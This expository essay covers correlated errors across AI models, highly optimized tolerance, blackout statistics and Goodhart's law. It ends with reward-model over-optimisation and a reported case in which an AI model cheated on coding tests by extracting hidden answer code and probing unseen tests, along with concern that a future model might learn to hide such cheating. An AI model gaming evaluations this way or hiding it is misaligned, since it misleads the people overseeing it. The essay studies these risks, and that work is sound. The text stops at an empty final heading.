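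In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the applicant the algorithm ranked second. If the second firm used its own ranking instead, it might spot a strong applicant whom the first firm overlooked.

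For example, suppose three applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Human rankings put the best applicant first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors, the two hires are together worth 2.483 on average if each firm ranks for itself, and 2.472 if both use the algorithm. Yet neither firm wants to be the only one to stop using the algorithm, because its own hire would then be worth 1.229 on average instead of 1.236.

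The loss in this example is less than half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm finds the best applicant 61 percent of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, some algorithm produces this result no matter how accurate the human rankings are. They did not show that real algorithms often produce it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the losses in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

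*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that firms can share an algorithm and still benefit from diversity if the algorithm combines many separate estimates. In its simulations, firms sharing such an algorithm hired slightly better than firms using different algorithms, and firms sharing an ordinary algorithm did worst. But combining estimates helps much less if they all have the same errors.

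### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed on 60 percent of their shared errors, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

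Random choice is a weak baseline, because test writers often include a wrong answer that looks right. Unrelated people would also choose that answer, so these figures do not show how much of the agreement comes from similar training. The cause matters less to someone who uses one model to check another, since the checker misses the error either way.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for accuracy:

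similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is. For example, two independent models that each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65 percent of the questions. If two models with those accuracies actually agree on 80 percent, their similarity is about 0.42. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

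Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's errors with those of other developers' models in the same group. The errors were more similar in the more accurate groups. They also had nine models mark the written answers of others, and the markers gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after a correction for accuracy. One marker, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51 percent to 41). This is a warning against using one model to supervise another, though the evidence comes from test questions and does not establish why the errors are similar.

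Three papers from 2026 found the same problem in other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* studied models that judge which of two answers is better, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* studied rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* studied forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. If the errors in n estimates have an average correlation of r, averaging the estimates is worth about as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones.

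| Task | Estimates | Average correlation | Equivalent independent estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging answers, leading models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Numerical estimates, small models | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Forecasting | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters will have put its probability too low. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is loose. In the judging experiment, leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as Google's Gemini models had with one another (0.40). The correlation between leading models and openly available ones was only 0.07, so choosing a different kind of model diversified errors more than choosing a different supplier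 did.

Taking a vote among models can be less accurate than using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. This is partly because the weaker models had equal votes. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

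### What diversity costs and what it gains

N-version programming is meant to protect against software errors by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and using the majority's output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program, then ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but they failed together substantially more often than independence would predict, since people working separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem.

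*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million test cases, compared with an expected 115 if the programs had failed independently. Many had the same geometrical mistake. They needed the smallest circle that contains three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

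Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and the other two in its group could usually outvote it. Voting could not help when two of the three programs made the same mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 cases.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the success rate from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, while mixing models helped somewhat. Stronger models' errors were less similar to those of other models, the reverse of what Kim and Goel found on multiple-choice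 questions, so it is too early to say that better models always have more similar errors.

Writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, and AI has made this much cheaper. But someone still has to maintain the versions and build the part that compares their outputs, and every version depends on that part. A company that uses two cloud providers likewise has to keep its data consistent between them, which creates new connections that can fail.

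A standard component may also be more reliable than anything its users could build, because many customers find its defects and one specialised team fixes them. Suppose each of 100 firms writes its own software, and each firm's software is down one day in 100. If they all switch to a shared product that is down one day in 1,000, each firm's downtime falls by nine-tenths, but all 100 are down together about once every three years. Sharing is still better for society unless 100 simultaneous outages do more than ten times as much harm as 100 separate ones. That is unlikely for online shops, but quite possible for hospitals that take one another's patients in an emergency. A firm choosing software has little reason to make this comparison, because its own downtime falls by the same amount whether or not sharing is better for society.

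## How optimisation exchanges small losses for rare large ones

When firms share a product, they exchange frequent small outages for rare large ones. Designers can make a similar exchange inside a single system by putting most of their limited protection where trouble is common, which makes everyday losses smaller and rare ones larger. In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed that this happens in many engineered and biological systems, and called it highly optimized tolerance (HOT).

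In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle illustrate the idea with a forest on a square grid, where each square holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The forester wants to maximise the yield, which is the average share of squares that still hold trees after the fire. If the trees are planted at random, the yield rises with planting density until about 59 percent of the squares are full. Beyond that, most trees belong to one connected cluster, so a single spark can burn much of the forest.

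Planning allows a much denser forest. In one simulation, sparks fell mostly near one corner of a 32-by-32 grid, and a program added trees one at a time, each where it raised the expected yield most. The yield passed 0.9. The finished forest had many firebreaks, which were lines of empty squares, where sparks were common and few elsewhere. Most fires therefore stayed small, but a rare spark far from that corner burned a large block.

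This forest copes very well with the sparks its designer expected. But a single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next block, whereas one more tree in a random forest changes little. And if sparks start landing evenly across a forest planned for one hot spot, they mostly hit the big blocks, and large fires become more common than small ones. Carlson and Doyle see the same pattern in computer networks, which tolerate the loss of a router but are extremely sensitive to software bugs. They also stress that the forest is a toy model and doesn't represent any real system.

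### Dividing a fixed budget

Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, analyse a simpler model that drops the grid and keeps only the budget. Several kinds of event can happen, and event i has probability p_i. The designer gives it an amount of protection r_i, which could be firebreaks, spare pumps or hours of training, and the amounts have to add up to a fixed total R. In the simplest version the loss from event i is l_i = 1/r_i, so doubling the protection halves the loss. (Manning and colleagues use 1/r_i − 1, which has the same optimum.) The designer's problem is then to

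minimise Σ p_i l_i = Σ p_i / r_i, with Σ r_i = R

Adding a small amount of protection δ to event i lowers the expected loss by about δ × p_i / r_i². If this gain were larger for one event than for another, the designer could do better by moving some protection to the first from the second. At the optimum, p_i / r_i² must therefore have the same value for every event. This makes r_i proportional to the square root of p_i:

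r_i = R √p_i / Σ √p_j

l_i = Σ √p_j / (R √p_i)

An event 100 times rarer than another gets a tenth of the protection and does ten times the damage. The table shows this for three events with a total protection of 1.

| Probability of event | Loss with equal shares | Optimised share | Loss with optimised share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 3 | 0.70 | 1.42 |
| 0.09 | 3 | 0.22 | 4.50 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.07 | 13.5 |
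| Expected loss | 3 | | 1.82 |

Optimising cuts the expected loss by almost 40 percent, and nine events out of ten do less than half the damage they did before. But the rarest event now causes a loss of 13.5 instead of 3. An operator may not find this out for a long time, because after 50 events there is still a 61 percent chance that the rare one has never happened. If it hasn't, the records will make the design look slightly better than it is.

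The calculation also depends on knowing the odds. If the true probabilities turn out to be 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the optimised design loses about 7.8 on average, while the equal one loses 3 whatever happens.

That is a drastic change, and a smaller error would do less harm. If the rare event's extra probability comes entirely from the common one, the optimised design remains the better choice until the rare event's true probability reaches about 11 percent, eleven times the estimate. Anyone with decent records is unlikely to misjudge a stable risk that badly. But conditions can change after the design is finished, or differ from those the designer tested, as they did at Microsoft.

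### A risk-averse design

Minimising the expected loss treats one loss of 13.5 as no worse than four and a half losses of 3. This makes sense for a large insurer, but not for a firm that a loss of 10 would bankrupt. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, argued that maximising the yield is a mistake for this reason, even if the odds are right and the firebreaks have no gaps. They had the forester maximise the average of a different quantity,

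u = (1 − s)^a / a

where s is the share of the forest that burns. If a is 1, this is the same as minimising the average loss. Lower values give more weight to large fires, and if a is below zero, losing the whole forest counts as infinitely bad.

On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the ordinary optimum had an average yield of 0.904. The yield fell to 0.900 with a at −3 and to 0.888 with a at −5, but very large fires became much rarer and total losses disappeared. With a at −5, burnt and empty squares together made up 11.2 percent of the forest, up from 9.6 percent, an increase of about a sixth. Few owners would refuse that exchange if the alternative was occasional ruin.

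Newman and colleagues say in a note that limiting large losses could raise the expected loss by more in other models, including the budget model. As a rough check, suppose the designer in the three-event example above minimises the expected square of the loss. Each event's share then becomes proportional to the cube root of its probability. The loss from the rarest event falls from 13.5 to 7.6, while the expected loss rises by only about 6 percent, from 1.82 to 1.92.

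They also conjectured that risk-averse designs would hold up better when the designer has the odds wrong. This is true in the example, where the risk-averse design loses 4.8 on average under the changed odds instead of 7.8, although equal shares would still have been better.

Optimisation doesn't have to produce extreme losses. The losses are large here because the designer optimised only for the average, and a modest change of objective removes much of the danger. That change makes results slightly worse in nearly every ordinary year, and the people who accept this may never see evidence that it prevented a disaster.

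### Bode's integral

In feedback control, engineers can prove that a related exchange is unavoidable under certain conditions. A feedback controller measures the effect of a disturbance and acts against it, as a thermostat does when a room cools. Acting takes time, so the correction for a fast disturbance may arrive after the disturbance has reversed and make things worse. In a shower with a long pipe, for example, people can correct for a slow change in temperature, but if they react to every quick one, the water swings between too hot and too cold.

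The sensitivity S(ω) is the factor by which the controller multiplies a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω. A value below 1 means that it suppresses the disturbance, and a value above 1 means that it amplifies it. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published the basis of the following result in 1945:

∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0, over all frequencies from zero to infinity

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the controller suppresses disturbances, so it must be positive at others. Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size from 0 to 1 hertz, and the equipment is too slow to have any effect above 3 hertz. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is −2.3, so the logarithm must average 1.15 over the 2 hertz in between to compensate. The controller therefore amplifies disturbances there by a factor of about 3.2 on average. If it cuts disturbances below 1 hertz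 to a hundredth, the factor rises to 10.

The result holds only if the system is linear and is stable with the controller running, and if the combined response of the controller and equipment falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. If it falls off only as 1/ω, a controller can suppress some disturbances without amplifying any, but real equipment nearly always has extra lags that rule this out. The zero on the right applies only if the controller and equipment are stable before the feedback loop is closed. If they are not, as with some fighter aircraft, the right side becomes π times the sum of the growth rates of the unstable motions, so the total amplification must exceed the total suppression.

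Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, compared the designer to someone digging a hole, who has to put the dirt somewhere. Faster equipment lets the designer spread the amplification over a wider range of frequencies. If the controller in the example could act up to 11 hertz, it could spread the same total widely enough that the amplification was only about 1.26. The integral therefore doesn't mean that a well-controlled system must have a dangerous weakness. Nor can it be used to predict whether an organisation that prevents small accidents will have large ones, since organisations aren't linear feedback loops.

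### How organisations use up slack

The designers in these models choose where to be vulnerable, but the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) how an organisation can become vulnerable without anyone choosing it. He pictured its daily work as a point that moves inside three boundaries. The organisation goes broke beyond the first, staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and there is an accident beyond the third. Managers push the work away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures tend to move it towards the third boundary.

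People notice at once when they are losing money or working too hard, but they often can't tell how close they are to an accident. This is especially true in systems with several layers of protection, because skipping one layer has no visible effect as long as the others hold. Rasmussen's examples included the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, where the first officer's early return to the wheelhouse did no harm whenever somebody else closed the doors.

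Rasmussen doubted that adding more margin would help for long, because the same pressures would use it up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and to train people to recover when they get near it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process in the history of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They tested the rings, found that one could survive more erosion than they had seen, and accepted the risk. Later flights brought worse damage. In January 1985, on the coldest launch up to then, gas got past the first ring in a joint. That April, one ring failed to seal at all, and the gas eroded the backup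 behind it. Each time, engineers and managers found a reason to accept the damage, and the next flight's damage looked normal by comparison.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules and weren't knowingly gambling with lives. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. They were asking managers to reject a risk that everyone, including the engineers, had officially accepted many times.

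The shuttle's record was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. *Challenger*'s last flight was the 25th of the programme. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38 percent chance of getting through the first 24 safely.

Neither account shows that drift is inevitable. Investigators find small departures from the rules after almost every accident, but rarely look for them in organisations that have had no accidents, where such departures may be just as common. Some industries, most clearly the airlines, have also moved away from the boundary for decades despite heavy pressure to cut costs.

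### Preventing small blackouts

Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and their colleagues built a similar drift into OPA, a computer model of the power grid. In the model, overloaded lines can set off a cascade within a day, while demand grows and engineers strengthen the grid over the years. *Resilience and performance of the power grid* (2020), which applies OPA to Spain's Balearic Islands, describes the main rules. A line counts as overloaded when it carries 90 percent of its limit, and it may then fail. After a blackout, engineers slightly raise the limits of the lines that failed or were overloaded.

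In the simulated grid, growing demand uses up spare capacity and blackouts prompt upgrades that restore some of it, so the grid keeps returning to a state close to its limit. In *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) suggest that real grids behave similarly, and that economic pressure to get the most out of existing lines also uses up spare capacity. They warn that some methods of suppressing small blackouts could eventually make large ones more likely.

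The likely reason is that small blackouts show engineers where the grid is weak. If operators become very good at rescuing one or two overloaded lines, the upgrades that a small blackout would have prompted never happen. Demand keeps growing, and when operators eventually fail to contain a disturbance, many more lines are close to their limits. Similarly, putting out every small forest fire can leave more fuel for a big one.

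The effect depends on the method. David Newman (who did not work on the forest model), Carreras and colleagues write in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* that some measures reduce blackouts of all sizes while leaving the ratio of large to small ones unchanged, which would still be a clear improvement. The argument also doesn't count against adding capacity before a blackout happens, because the danger comes from letting the grid run closer to its limits.

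There is little direct evidence from real grids. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010) quotes a finding by Paul Hines and colleagues that large blackouts in the United States did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite efforts to prevent them. This is consistent with OPA, but also with many other explanations, including underinvestment, so it doesn't show that preventing small blackouts caused any of the large ones.

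### Do blackout sizes follow a power law?

Much of the evidence for these theories comes from the distribution of blackout sizes, which seems to have a heavy tail. If sizes follow a power law, the probability density of a blackout of size s is proportional to s^(−τ), so large blackouts become rare more quickly when the exponent τ is higher. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier estimates of τ, most of them based on the power or energy that customers lost. They include 1.6 for New Zealand, 1.7 for Norway, 1.8 for China, and values from 1.3 to 2.0 for North America.

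When τ is below 2, the rare, very large blackouts cause most of the total loss. At 1.7, blackouts over a given size become five times rarer when that size grows tenfold. Because they are also ten times larger, each tenfold step up in size adds twice as much to the total loss as the step before. In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) similarly found that large blackouts posed a greater risk than medium ones in the western grid.

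The answer changes if we count customers instead. In *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) fitted only the largest American blackouts and found an exponent close to that of American city populations, where τ is about 2.4. At that value, blackouts ten times larger are more than 20 times rarer, so each tenfold size range adds less than half as much to the total as the range below it. They attribute some lower estimates to fits that included small blackouts, which don't follow the same curve.

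It is also hard to be sure that the curve is a power law. Marković and Gros (2013), in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, point out that over a limited range a log-normal distribution can look almost the same, although its tail eventually falls faster. Aaron Clauset and colleagues (2009) tested 24 data sets that researchers had described as power laws, including American blackouts from 1984 to 2002. A power law fitted the blackouts well, but they couldn't rule out a log-normal, so the evidence for a heavy tail is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape.

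Even if the power law is real, several mechanisms could produce it. The OPA model is based on one of them, self-organised criticality. The standard illustration is a sandpile built one grain at a time, which steepens until it is only just stable. After that, a single grain may move nothing or start an avalanche of any size. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) found in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* that 15 years of North American blackouts gave results of the same form as a simulated sandpile. Nesti and colleagues reply that this is an analogy and doesn't identify a mechanism. Other cascade models produce mostly very small and very large blackouts, with few in between. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) tried to reconcile this pattern with the power law in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* by varying the lines' tolerance and the rules for how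 they fail.

In a HOT system, large losses happen where the designer chose to put few resources into protection, whereas in a sandpile an ordinary disturbance grows large by chance. In the budget model, l_i is proportional to 1/√p_i, so p_i is proportional to 1/l_i², which is a power law. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Re-inventing Willis*, object that Carlson and Doyle get this result because they assume power laws from the start, such as the rule that losses fall as 1/r.

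They are right about the shape of the tail. If the loss were −ln r instead, the same optimisation would give an exponential tail, which is not heavy. But the optimum would still leave rarer events with larger losses, as long as each extra unit of protection helps less than the one before and the same rule applies to every event.

HOT fits some data better than others. In two dimensions, the budget model predicts that the chance of a fire larger than s falls roughly as s^(−0.5), which is close to what researchers have measured for real forest fires. The version that Newman, Girvan and Farmer solved predicts s^(−1.5), which is too steep. Manning and colleagues argue that this second version applies only where protection is plentiful, and that most data come from large events in places where protection is scarce. For blackouts in the western United States, Hartmann and colleagues report that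 earlier researchers found a close fit when they measured size by power lost, but not by number of customers affected.

The timing of failures may be a better test, because self-organised criticality predicts that they are correlated over long periods. Hartmann and colleagues looked for this correlation in records of individual generator and power line failures. They found mostly random noise, with signs of self-organised criticality over longer periods, while repair times fitted HOT better. Both mechanisms may therefore be at work, but most of these single-component failures never caused a blackout.

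Nesti and colleagues offer a simpler explanation based on the enormous size of a few cities. In their model, a cascade splits the grid into pieces, and the size of the blackout depends mainly on the largest city in a piece that is short of power. They simulated the German grid with its lines at 70 percent of their limits, and nearly 98 percent of the blackouts involved only one split. But the German model had fewer than 600 nodes, too few to reproduce the power law.

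The explanations have different practical consequences. In the OPA model, the benefit of a stronger grid fades as demand catches up. If city sizes are responsible, stronger lines make large blackouts only modestly less likely, because they don't change how many people live in the largest cities. Nesti and colleagues therefore suggest spending more on local generation and storage. Blackouts that last far longer than usual are much rarer than blackouts that affect far more customers than usual, so a hospital with enough fuel for a fixed number of hours can get through most blackouts, however many other customers lose power.

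## What happens when a measure becomes a target

The forester in Carlson and Doyle's model could calculate the yield and optimise it directly. People who run hospitals, schools or banks usually can't measure their goal so precisely, so they optimise a proxy, and a proxy can keep improving while the goal gets worse. Anyone who watches only the proxy won't notice the decline until something else reveals it. Paul Christiano's scenario for a whole society depends on this possibility.

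In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote about attempts to control the British economy through its money supply. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Her version is simpler but too strong, since Goodhart described only a tendency.

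The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related point in the same decade. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law is about a measure losing its meaning, and Campbell added that the work being measured can also suffer, as when teachers drop subjects that are not in the exam.

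### Four ways a proxy comes loose

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that often occur together.

The regressional variant requires only imperfect measurement. If a firm tests a thousand applicants and hires the one with the highest score, it selects for both ability and luck on the day, so the new employee will probably be less able than the score suggests. A more accurate test narrows this gap, but some of it remains unless the test is exact.

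In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down at the extremes. Wind speed rises with height near the ground, for example, but follows a different pattern above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. An engineer who learned the rule from short masts would go wrong by applying it to very high ones. (Banks' "value at risk" figures can mislead for a similar reason.)

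In the causal variant, acting on the system can also change the relationship between the measure and the goal. Windy sites suit wind turbines, but each turbine slows the wind behind it. Wind measurements taken before construction will therefore overstate what a crowded site can produce, even if they were accurate and nobody cheated.

The adversarial variant involves people with goals of their own. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect it, which counting the dead snakes more carefully would not have prevented.

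### How far to trust a high score

Let V be the true value of an option, X the error in measuring it, and U = V + X the proxy score. If V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected true value of an option with score u is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

When the two variances are equal, an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. That is half its score but still well above the average of zero, and an option that scores 6 would have a higher expected value of 3. Whoever is choosing can allow for this shortfall in advance.

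Heavy-tailed errors behave differently. The error in the last column below also has a variance of 1, but its probability density, 2/(π(1 + x²)²), falls off far more slowly than a normal density.

| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |
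| 20 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

When a score is the sum of an option's true value and a measurement error, an option can score 10 because it is very good or because the error is very large. If true value and error follow the same normal distribution, these are equally rare, and the most likely explanation is a true value of 5 and an error of 5. If the error has a heavy tail instead, a very large error is much more likely than a true value of even 5, so the options with the highest scores are mostly ordinary ones with large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores brings the expected true value all the way back to the average.

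This matters most to people who stake something on the score. Suppose a firm can cope if an investment delivers half of what its score predicts. With normal errors, that margin is enough on average at any score. With heavy-tailed errors, it is enough up to a score of about 3, but at 4 the firm gets a third of what it expected, and at 20 it gets 1 percent. The heavy-tailed proxy is slightly better than the normal one at low scores, so testing it on ordinary options would not reveal the problem.

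In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation of a proxy is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They show that the tail of the error distribution can determine which applies. For thick-tailed errors, they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, choosing from a group narrower than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. Choosing safely from the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few social statistics approach.

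In the cases so far, the chosen option is at worst average. For its true value to fall below average, the error has to be larger where the true value is lower. Suppose a town always hires the builder with the lowest bid, and the lowest bidders save money by leaving out the steel reinforcement. The harder the town searches for a low bid, the weaker its buildings get. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, constructed a mathematical case of this kind, in which the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises. They also found that if the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the goal keeps improving as the proxy rises, even when the goal and the error are correlated.

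### The 2022 reward model experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the best-known experiment on over-optimisation. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second program trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. These scores are a proxy for what people want.

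Collecting enough human judgements to see where this goes wrong would have been expensive, so the three OpenAI researchers used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these pairs to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

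"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" studies two methods of optimising a language model's answers against a proxy score. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, repeated adjustments to the model make high-scoring answers more likely. The paper measures how far each method has gone by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimised model gives each answer with the same probability as the original and grows as the two differ more. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

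With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the second, it does so at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score began to fall only after more optimisation.

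The formula for normal errors can't explain the fall, because under it the true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of the answers it learned from, and keep scoring longer answers higher even when they are far too long. Kwa and colleagues later tested two openly available reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. They suspect, but did not establish, that the gold score fell because error and true value depend on each other.

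The decline in these experiments was gradual. It would seem sudden only to someone who followed the proxy score and then asked people what they thought of the answers.

### What later experiments changed

In 2022 it was unclear how much more optimisation a proxy could stand if it learned from more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an answer. In their theory, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

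√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation gains nothing and may do harm. Extra data raises that limit very slowly. If the data is what limits the gain, doubling it means raising M to its fourth power, which turns a thousand comparisons into a trillion.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the highest gold scores closely, though for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted them about as well. Their gold standard was again a program, and they have not yet tested the formula with human preferences.

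The rise and fall is not universal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which overstates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation encourages. The paper cites work from 2025 in which the true reward could rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix over-optimisation in those methods.

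Two recent studies used tasks with known correct answers, so neither needed a program to stand in for human judgement. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions with a proxy reward, which rose during training. On 320 questions kept out of training, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The answers also grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search program whose training reward held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. The reward gave partial credit, so the program could keep its score up while getting fewer answers exactly right.

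These are individual training runs, and people are more likely to write up failures than runs where nothing went wrong. They show that a large loss can fail to show up in the training score, but not how often this happens.

### A score that depends on how cheating counts

The models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their proxies deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, reported on its attempt to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by the time a person needs, that a model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

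METR detected a higher rate of cheating in the model than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see.

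| How METR treats attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

No way of scoring these attempts is neutral. Counting them as failures may underrate a model that could have solved the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Discarding them removes several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR considers none of the resulting figures robust. It relied on other test results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

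METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI had noticed the problem and reported it. It would worry more if a future model seemed much better behaved, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. The rate of detected cheating is itself a proxy, and a developer who trains a model to lower that rate puts pressure on it. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.)

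### Waiting times in English hospitals

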